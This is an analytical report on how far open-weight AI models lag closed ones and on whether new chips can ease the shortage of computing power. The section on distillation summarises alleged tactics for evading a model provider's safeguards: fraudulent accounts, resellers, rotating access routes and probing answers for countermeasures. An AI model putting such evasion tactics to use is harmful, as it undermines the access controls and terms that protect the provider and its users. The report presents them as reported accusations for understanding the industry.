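Software that chooses a model for each job could make switching between models almost effortless. Google's Gemini agent already picks between Gemini and Claude based on quality and cost. Its users don't have to rewrite anything when a cheaper model appears, but they must trust Google to choose fairly between its own model and a competitor's.

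## How far behind are open-weight models, and will releases continue?

Customers who dislike a provider's price or terms can keep using an open-weight model by switching to another company that runs it or by running it themselves, whereas with a closed model they have to switch to a different model.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms, including Groq, Fireworks AI and Together AI, that offered this coding and agent model through an API on the day its weights came out in October. All seven run the same weights, so none can charge more for a better model, and they compete on price, speed and reliability. Answers can still be slightly worse on some platforms because of mistakes in setting up the model.

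Nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied its weights. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a converted copy of Meta's model, and it would still work if Meta deleted its own files. Anthropic's customers had no such protection when the company temporarily withdrew Fable and Mythos in 2026. But a downloaded copy's capability is fixed, so access to the frontier still depends on what developers release next.

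Developers already use open-weight models heavily. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they aren't typical of all users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing. Mozilla blames poor tools for the difference, since only 17% complained about the models' performance.

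### Weights, data and licences

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source. Open-weight developers publish the finished model, while open-source developers also publish the training data and code so that others can study how the model was made and rebuild it. Some research groups do this, such as Ai2 with its OLMo models, but commercial developers rarely do. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

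With only the weights, people can use a model or adapt it with a little more training, but they can't build its successor. If the developer loses interest, users of an open-weight model can't continue its work the way programmers can take over abandoned open-source software.

Licences limit what people may do with the weights. Permissive ones, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek uses MIT, while Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own terms. The licences for Muse Spark Open and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, requires a security review from companies above $10 billion. Some licences forbid certain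 uses or require users to display the model's name. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models let it restrict use remotely. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested many of these conditions.

The revenue thresholds matter most for prices. They exempt small firms and universities, but let the developer collect a share of revenue from the large hosts whose competition would otherwise push the price down to the running cost. If a host spends $2 on computing per million tokens and owes the developer 20% of its revenue, it can't charge less than $2.50 without losing money.

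### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure an open model's lag at release is to compare dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the open model to when the open model's weights were released. Scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score.

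By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. If each new open model starts two months behind and its successor arrives four months later, the lag climbs from two months to six and averages four. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore understates the lag users experience.

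Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, between January and May 2026. In October 2025, it estimated the lag at three months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, which puts K2.6 at least five months behind. But individual scores are rough, and K2.6's uncertainty interval, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

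Using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, Mozilla found that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. In that time, the length of task that closed models can complete grows by a factor of 1.74. So when the best closed model can complete a task that takes a person 12 hours, an open one can complete a task that takes about seven.

Two analyses from the summer of 2026 looked for a trend in how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each era. In the era of reasoning models, this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to a new version of DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents,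 Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, started from a chart of Artificial Analysis' main index, on which open-weight models' lag had been shrinking since mid-2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026, the same day on which Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro to be 93 days behind. Dborin then repeated the exercise for 18 measures from the same tester. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. It had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most of the other measures.

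A separate comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how many months open models took to pass each score level after a closed model first did. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

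| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall index, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall index, best American open model on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks an agent completes | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 measures | Just under 5 months |
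| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first models of the agent era | 4.8 or 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Cloutier and colleagues found a halving partly because they measured how long open models took to match the first model of each era. That time can fall while open models stay just as far behind the newest model. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7. The result also depends on which model counts as the first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third between the last two eras.

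Raschka's release-day figures show no steady decline in the lag either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The choice of test accounts for more of the disagreement. Developers can train their models on public benchmarks or on close imitations of them. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert judges that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed developers do, because good scores help them raise money and win users. He also considers closed models more robust than open models with similar scores.

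When it launched Ergo, Amazon (2026) published results that fit this explanation. It tested open and closed models on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) | Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's software tasks, private | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
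| Amazon's very long tasks, private | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats both closed models on the public test but trails them by 20 points or more on the private software tasks. On the very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scores more than five times as high as Kimi. Amazon built both Ergo and the private tests, so Ergo's lead over Kimi may partly reflect bias, but that wouldn't explain why Ergo falls so far behind.

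These tests differ in more than secrecy. Kimi also scores about half as much as Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, which is new but public. Open developers' models seem to do best on work that the field has measured for a while, such as ordinary coding, and worst on long or unfamiliar work. But private tests can also overstate the lag, because testers often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service and use another host, which may have set the model up badly.

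A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models lag the frontier by three to five months on routine work that resembles the popular benchmarks. Six to ten months is a safer estimate for long, unusual or security-related work.

### Closed models that the public can't use

All of these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available, when its developer has usually had it for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it put Fable 5 on general sale.

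If Fable 5.1 had gone unreleased for as long, its capability would have existed for 207 days by 3 December, not the 93 Raschka counted. Open developers also take time to publish a model after training it, so part of this delay cancels out when comparing the two groups' skill. But the whole delay counts for a user who wants to know how far a downloadable model is from the best one in existence. For that purpose, every figure in the table of lags is a minimum, and the true distance grows whenever closed developers hold a model back for longer.

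### Why companies give weights away

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell its model. This makes sense if the developer earns its money from something else, or if it would gain more from wide use than from sales.

Amazon is the clearest example. It sells cloud computing, and *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked it for an open-weight model from an American provider. Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon designed it together with its own inference chip, which gives customers who like the free model a reason to rent Amazon's computers. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's standard service produces more than 400 tokens a second and that a preview version on the new chip reaches 2,200.

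Free models also hurt competitors. Lambert mentions an old strategy in the software business of making the products that go with your own as cheap as possible. If good models cost little, customers have more left to spend on cloud services, chips or applications, and companies that depend on selling models can't charge as much for them. Meta gets most of its income from advertising, so it loses little when the price of models falls.

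Releasing open models can also attract outside developers. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* describes how Chinese companies gained attention and users in 2023 and 2024 by opening models that were worse than the best American ones. Researchers and start-ups who build on a model get used to its tools, and some of their improvements reach the company that released it. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that scientists in both countries used to experiment on Meta's Llama and now use Alibaba's Qwen.

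China's circumstances favour this approach. Fortune (2026) points to tighter capital, less access to powerful chips and a smaller pool of profits at home. A company with too few chips to serve the world's customers loses less by letting foreign hosts serve them. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese theory that countries lead in AI through widespread adoption rather than a single breakthrough. The commission leaves open whether China chose this path or adapted to its limits. The answer affects how long the releases will last, because a company that opened its models out of necessity may close them once it has enough chips and customers.

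### Who pays for the next model?

Epoch AI's October 2026 report on how Chinese AI companies make money identifies five sources of income: consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect earnings from cloud computing and advertising. Releasing open weights mainly reduces income from selling access to models, because other hosts can undercut the developer. Licence fees can recover some of that income, which explains the $20 million thresholds. Developers keep the other three sources, which favour a large company with its own cloud, such as Alibaba, over a specialist such as Moonshot.

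The amounts are small compared with those of the American leaders. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August. The six leading Chinese companies have about a tenth of that, so together they may earn around $10 billion a year. Anthropic spent almost that much on computing in the third quarter alone.

Investors have covered the difference so far. Nolan (2026) reported that in August DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later. DeepSeek's fundraising and Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores suggest that neither had happened by the autumn, but under that forecast the effect on models might not appear until well into 2027.

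A company's policy on open weights can change within months, as Alibaba's did in 2026. That spring, Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo, which ChinaTalk attributed to both companies' need to make money. In August, Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its largest "Max" models with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers can use the model only through Alibaba's own cloud and apps, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba still plans to open the smaller Qwen4 models.

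Meta has adopted the same division between open and proprietary models. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company opened Muse Spark soon after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. Opening the second-best model attracts developers and competes with rivals' cheap products, while the best one earns money. If this became the general practice, open weights would still provide access to a fixed level of capability, but the lag would include however long each company chose to wait.

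### How much depends on distillation from rivals?

Open models might also stay close to the frontier because their developers learn from closed ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic considers it legitimate for a company to distill its own large model into a smaller one, but objects to rivals distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

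In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies wrote that distillation makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. That month Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers, with 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone, according to a second-hand summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The larger number may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

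The practice is attractive because it produces useful training data cheaply. If 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would contain 32 billion tokens and cost about $1.3 million at Fable 5.2's price. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so 32 billion would be less than 0.2% of that, far too little to replace ordinary training text. But it is a lot of worked reasoning and agent behaviour for the later stages of training, and human experts would charge much more to write it.

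If Anthropic's and the agencies' attribution is correct, companies collected Claude's answers, but the accusations don't show how much worse the resulting models would have been without those answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Lambert wrote in February that constant distillation probably explains a large part of how open models keep up, but that it matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because models then learn from their own attempts at a task. Interconnects predicts that restricting distillation will not decide the balance between open and closed models.

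Both sides have an interest in their answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Lambert builds and promotes open models. Comparing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo doesn't settle the dispute. Moonshot, which is accused of distillation, was about three months ahead of Amazon on Raschka's measure, but Ergo beats Kimi on Amazon's private tasks. The two companies also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate one cause.

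### What happens if the countermeasures work?

Closed developers forbid distillation in their terms, block whole regions and shut down suspicious accounts. The evasive tactics the agencies describe suggest that these restrictions are hard to enforce. Companies spread requests over several providers, buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and switch to another route when one is blocked. They also check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. A single request for coding help looks much the same whether it comes from a programmer or a competitor, so stricter checks also inconvenience legitimate customers.

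If the checks succeeded anyway, the effect on the lag would depend on whether distillation saves open developers a fixed amount of time on each model or lets them advance faster. If it only saves them two months of preparing training material for each model, a four-month lag would become six months and stay there. If they advanced at only 80% of the closed developers' speed without distillation, the lag would grow by 2.4 months a year, from 4 months to 6.4 after one year and 8.8 after two.

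The head start seems the more likely explanation, because open developers could replace some of the lost material with reinforcement learning and could learn from one another's models. But they can't learn an ability from one another that none of them has, so they might also lose some pace. Closed developers could cause a similar delay without catching anyone distilling, by holding back their models, since a rival can't distil a model it can't use.

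### How the lag could grow

The current lag depends on very few companies. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, the lag on 3 December could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days instead of 93. Training a strong model every few months is expensive, and most people who benefit from open weights don't pay the developer. Amazon has the money to keep releasing models for years, and because it aims to sell cloud services, it doesn't need to profit from the model itself. Moonshot has to persuade investors or find customers.

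Developers could keep releasing models but under licences that make them less useful. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June and attached conditions to GLM-5.3 in August. A review that applies only above $10 billion affects hardly anyone. But if developers lowered the $20 million threshold for hosts to $1 million, many more hosts would need their consent, and developers would have nearly as much control over the price as owners of closed models.

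Followers also need to find out how the leaders' models work. Lambert says Chinese developers share their methods with one another more openly than American ones do, and Cloutier and colleagues argue that rivals eventually work out every important advance. A possible exception is training on how customers use a product. Interconnects suggests closed developers may gain a lasting advantage by learning directly from people who work with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Rivals can't copy this from a published paper, and a developer doesn't see how people use its model when other companies host it.

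If every developer stopped publishing weights today, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work as it does now, but in a year it would be about 15 months behind the frontier.

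## Can new chips relieve the shortage of computing power?

Open-weight models and price competition help users less while chips are scarce. New chips could ease the shortage by producing more tokens per dollar or unit of electricity, or by adding to the world's stock of chips. Users will benefit only if the new designs avoid parts that are already scarce, outsiders can buy or rent the chips, and supply grows faster than demand.

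### Why memory limits speed

Because a chip has to read a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, from memory each time, the most that a single user can get is roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory delivers each second. If a model has 50 billion active parameters, each stored in one byte, those weights take up 50 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Nvidia with the Chinese company Huawei. It can therefore read the weights 160 times a second, which limits one user to 160 tokens a second.

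Serving one user at 160 tokens a second leaves the chip's arithmetic units almost idle. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 100 billion operations. A chip that can do 5,000 trillion operations a second has enough capacity for 50,000 tokens a second, and one user takes up 0.3% of that. If the chip had to read only the weights, it could serve about 310 users at that speed before arithmetic became the limit.

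Long conversations keep real chips well below this. For every token, the chip also has to read that user's key-value cache, the stored results for the earlier text. If each cache takes up 5 gigabytes, batching has the following effect:

| Users in the batch | Data read per round of tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 GB | 145 | 145 |
| 10 | 100 GB | 80 | 800 |
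| 40 | 250 GB | 32 | 1,280 |

The total can't exceed 1,600 tokens a second however many users join, because the chip can read only 1,600 caches of that size in a second. In a mixture-of-experts model, batching helps even less at first, because different users' tokens need different experts, so the chip reads much more than 50 gigabytes per round.

Agents make caches especially important. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on Nvidia and AMD chips. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced 413 of output. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than its B200, but a server full of B300s held about twice as much cached text, 43 million tokens instead of 22 million. The model's weights take up the same space on both servers, so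 all the extra memory can hold cached text.

When a model reads a new document, the chip can process many input tokens each time it loads the weights. Its speed therefore depends more on arithmetic and less on memory than when the model writes output. Some designers now make separate chips for reading input and for writing output.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Part of the gain came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers. These numbers have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so this source of improvement is nearly exhausted.

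A gain of 32% a year is valuable but much smaller than the 5- to 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score. Over 2.5 years, hardware improving at this rate would halve the cost of an answer, while a fivefold yearly fall would cut it about 56-fold.

Computation per dollar is also an imperfect guide to the cost of generating tokens. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for computing speed. If those trends had continued, chips would have become steadily worse suited to inference.

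Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The ratio of the two implies that the average unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. Designers have evidently begun to improve the parts that were limiting inference, so estimates based only on arithmetic will understate how many tokens new data centres can produce.

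### Chips that Google and Amazon design

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) does the large matrix multiplications that make up language models and lacks much of what a general-purpose chip needs. According to Epoch AI, Google also saves money by paying manufacturing partners such as Broadcom instead of buying finished chips from Nvidia, but it has to maintain its own software.

TPUs already add a lot of capacity. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. That was twice the previous quarter's total and about a third of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in an average quarter this year.

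For years Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, and others could only rent them through its cloud, but in 2026 it began selling them to outside companies such as Anthropic. Few others have taken up TPUs so far. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that among leading model developers, it is mostly Google that trains on them, though many developers don't say what they use.

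Amazon has a similar plan for its Trainium chips, which customers can rent through its cloud. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built around these chips for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. OpenAI also has its own chip, Jalapeño, and has been in talks to install it in an SB Energy data centre, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

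A chip that a company reserves for its own models can still help others. If OpenAI runs ChatGPT on Jalapeño, it needs fewer Nvidia chips, which leaves more for everyone else. But outsiders can't run open-weight models on such a chip, so it doesn't protect them if the company raises prices or withdraws service.

### AMD and the software problem

AMD sells its chips openly, and on paper they match Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating tokens. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300 both have a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, according to Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean. However, AMD's software is less mature.

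When Quilici and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's. At that speed, Nvidia would be cheaper even if AMD gave its chips away, because the customer would still have to pay for the building and the electricity. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's lead at one speed was more than 20-fold. AMD did better on Moonshot's Kimi K3, where its chips running ATOM, its own inference software, beat Nvidia's most advanced rack on performance per dollar at some speeds. But most AI developers don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks features they need.

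Software improvements can also change how chips rank. Until 21 August, the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B200 moved ahead after engineers improved vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. AMD could narrow the gap in the same way, and better software would get more tokens out of AMD chips already in data centres.

Nvidia benefits from nearly two decades of work on CUDA, the platform programmers use to write code for its chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of AI chips cited in research papers in 2026, so new methods usually run on Nvidia first. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without adjustment.

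Adapting a model to a different chip, like switching to a different model, has a largely fixed cost, which deters small customers most. Suppose the move takes $2 million of engineering and then saves 20% on computing. A company that spends $50 million a year on computing would recover the cost in about ten weeks, but one that spends $500,000 would need 20 years. The smaller company can still benefit by buying tokens from a host that has made the switch. Coding agents may eventually do much of this work, but OpenAI's agents still fail most coding tasks for inference software.

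### Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips matter mainly in China, where American export controls limit the supply of Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, half that of the B300, so it would give the single user in the first example 80 tokens a second. It has no official price, but Epoch assumes about $20,000, half its assumed price for the B300. At those prices, the two chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

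In practice the Ascend probably does worse than this. Blablová and Rahman, also writing for Epoch AI, describe Chinese chip software as prone to bugs and poorly documented compared with CUDA.

Volume is the larger problem. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output should equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would add less than 4% to it. Only about 320,000 of Huawei's chips will be the 950DT. The 950PR will account for 750,000 and uses slower, more plentiful memory. Because that memory transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, the chip would write only 32 tokens a second in the example, so Huawei intends it for reading input.

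Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each of the next two generations, but Epoch expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even so, they may let a Chinese company that can't get enough Nvidia chips run a model it otherwise couldn't.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras and Groq avoid slow reads from external memory by storing a model's weights in small, very fast memory on the processor itself. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut dozens of chips. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes and reads them at 21,000 terabytes a second, according to the technical blog youngju.dev (2026). An earlier Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes and reads them at roughly 80 terabytes a second, according to an estimate in Caballo Compute's *InferBench*.

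The price of this speed is capacity. Storing DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters in one byte each takes 1,600 gigabytes, and the number of chips that requires varies enormously:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 12 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 37 |
| Groq, earlier chip | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | about 7,000 |

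Conversations also take up memory. A 5-gigabyte cache would fill a ninth of a Cerebras wafer's memory or all the memory on 22 of the Groq chips. These designs therefore suit customers who will pay extra for quick answers, such as those who use the faster mode of Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic charges double. They are less suited to serving long conversations cheaply to many people.

Customers can buy tokens from both companies without owning the hardware. AIMultiple reports that Nvidia has also added a chip based on Groq's approach, called the Groq 3 LPU, to Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell. This could make fast inference more widely available, but it does little to give customers an alternative to Nvidia.

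### Chips for one model, and analogue chips

Designers can go further and build chips that run only one kind of model. The start-up Etched designs chips for transformers alone, and another, Taalas, wires the weights of a particular model into the circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. This specialization saves space and energy, but the chip loses its value if developers move to a different model architecture or, in Taalas' case, release a better model.

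If such a chip costs $50 million to develop and saves 50 cents per million tokens, it has to produce 100 trillion tokens to pay for itself. That is a poor investment for a frontier model, because Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months and Fable 5.1 after two. General-purpose chips stay useful much longer. In Epoch's data, the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip did. A hard-wired chip makes more sense for a model good enough that people expect to use it for years, so such chips would widen fixed-level access.

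Analogue chips do arithmetic with physical quantities instead of digits. For example, a chip can store a weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When it applies a voltage to the cell, the current that flows is the voltage times the conductance, so the multiplication happens where the weight is stored. Optical chips can similarly multiply by changing the strength of a beam of light. Both could save much of the energy digital chips use to move data.

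But physical quantities are noisy, and small errors can build up as results pass through a model's many layers. Converting numbers from digital form and back also uses up part of the saving, and optical designs still need somewhere to store billions of weights. Neither technology is among the chips that Quilici and colleagues tested or planned to add, so buyers can't yet compare either one with a B300 on real work. Light is already useful for carrying data between chips, which is much easier than computing with it.

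### Why a new design may not add supply

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including those designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. Most also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a process called advanced packaging.

Some of these inputs are much scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing. If there is enough memory for six million chips and a newcomer secures enough for one million, its rivals can make only five million. Users gain only if the newcomer's chips produce more tokens than its rivals' chips would have with the same memory.

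Chips with on-chip memory avoid this problem because they don't need high-bandwidth memory, but they use far more silicon. The six B300s in the table contain about 10,000 square millimetres of processor silicon, less than a quarter of a Cerebras wafer. Holding the same weights takes 37 wafers, or roughly 170 times as much silicon. The wafers produce tokens faster, which makes up for some of the difference, but running many large models this way would still quickly use up the spare manufacturing capacity.

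Finished chips then need electricity, about 1,000 watts each. A calculator from Stanford assumes that the supply of computing power grows only as fast as the slowest-growing input among chips, memory, energy and networks. The rule is crude, since companies can partly substitute one input for another, but it explains why a cheaper chip may not help. If a site has 100 megawatts and can't get more, chips that cost half as much but use the same power for the same work won't let it produce more tokens.

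For such a site, work per megawatt matters more than work per dollar. For this reason, Artificial Analysis now tests how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. Nvidia claims its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. If that holds in practice, replacing the chips at existing sites would add more capacity in the next few years than most alternatives could. The cloud company CoreWeave began offering Rubin systems to early customers in September.

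### Rents and demand in 2026

Rents show whether supply is keeping up with demand. In spring 2026, the rent for an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports an index from the company Ornn in which the rent for a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, reached $8.92 an hour by early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis' index showed a smaller rise over the same three months, from $5.52 to $6.62. Both indexes rose, but their levels differ, so the spring and December figures may not be strictly comparable.

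Higher chip rents raise the cost of a token. The chip in the first example, serving ten users, produces 2.9 million tokens an hour. A million tokens cost $1.42 when the chip rents for $4.08 an hour and $3.10 when it rents for $8.92. Yet Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions this year. Token prices can fall despite higher rents if newer models and better software get more tokens from each hour of chip time, or if sellers accept lower margins.

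In late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and brokers told the publication that some start-ups were trying to sublet servers. SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11, and Anthropic handed back some chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. New American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad also freed capacity. A cloud executive quoted by Сизов put that capacity at perhaps a gigawatt, too little to cause a glut.

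This evidence doesn't yet show that the shortage is ending. SpaceX's reduced rent was still above both indexes, and Ornn recorded only one dip after the restrictions took effect. Several months of falling rents while usage keeps growing would be much stronger evidence.

Contract prices show a similar pattern over a longer period. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), customers pay about $40 million a year for a megawatt of AI computing on contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building that capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years.

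Sellers would be unlikely to accept less than half the short-term price for five years if they expected that price to last, so the gap suggests they expect rents to fall. The evidence is weak, because a long contract also helps a seller borrow money, and companies may have signed some of these contracts before rents rose. For now, a university or start-up that can't commit for five years pays two to four times as much as a large company that can.

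The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Part of that increase covers higher rental prices, so their use of computing is growing more slowly than their spending. Their use can still grow faster than total supply for a while, because most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, as Epoch AI argues in a separate analysis.

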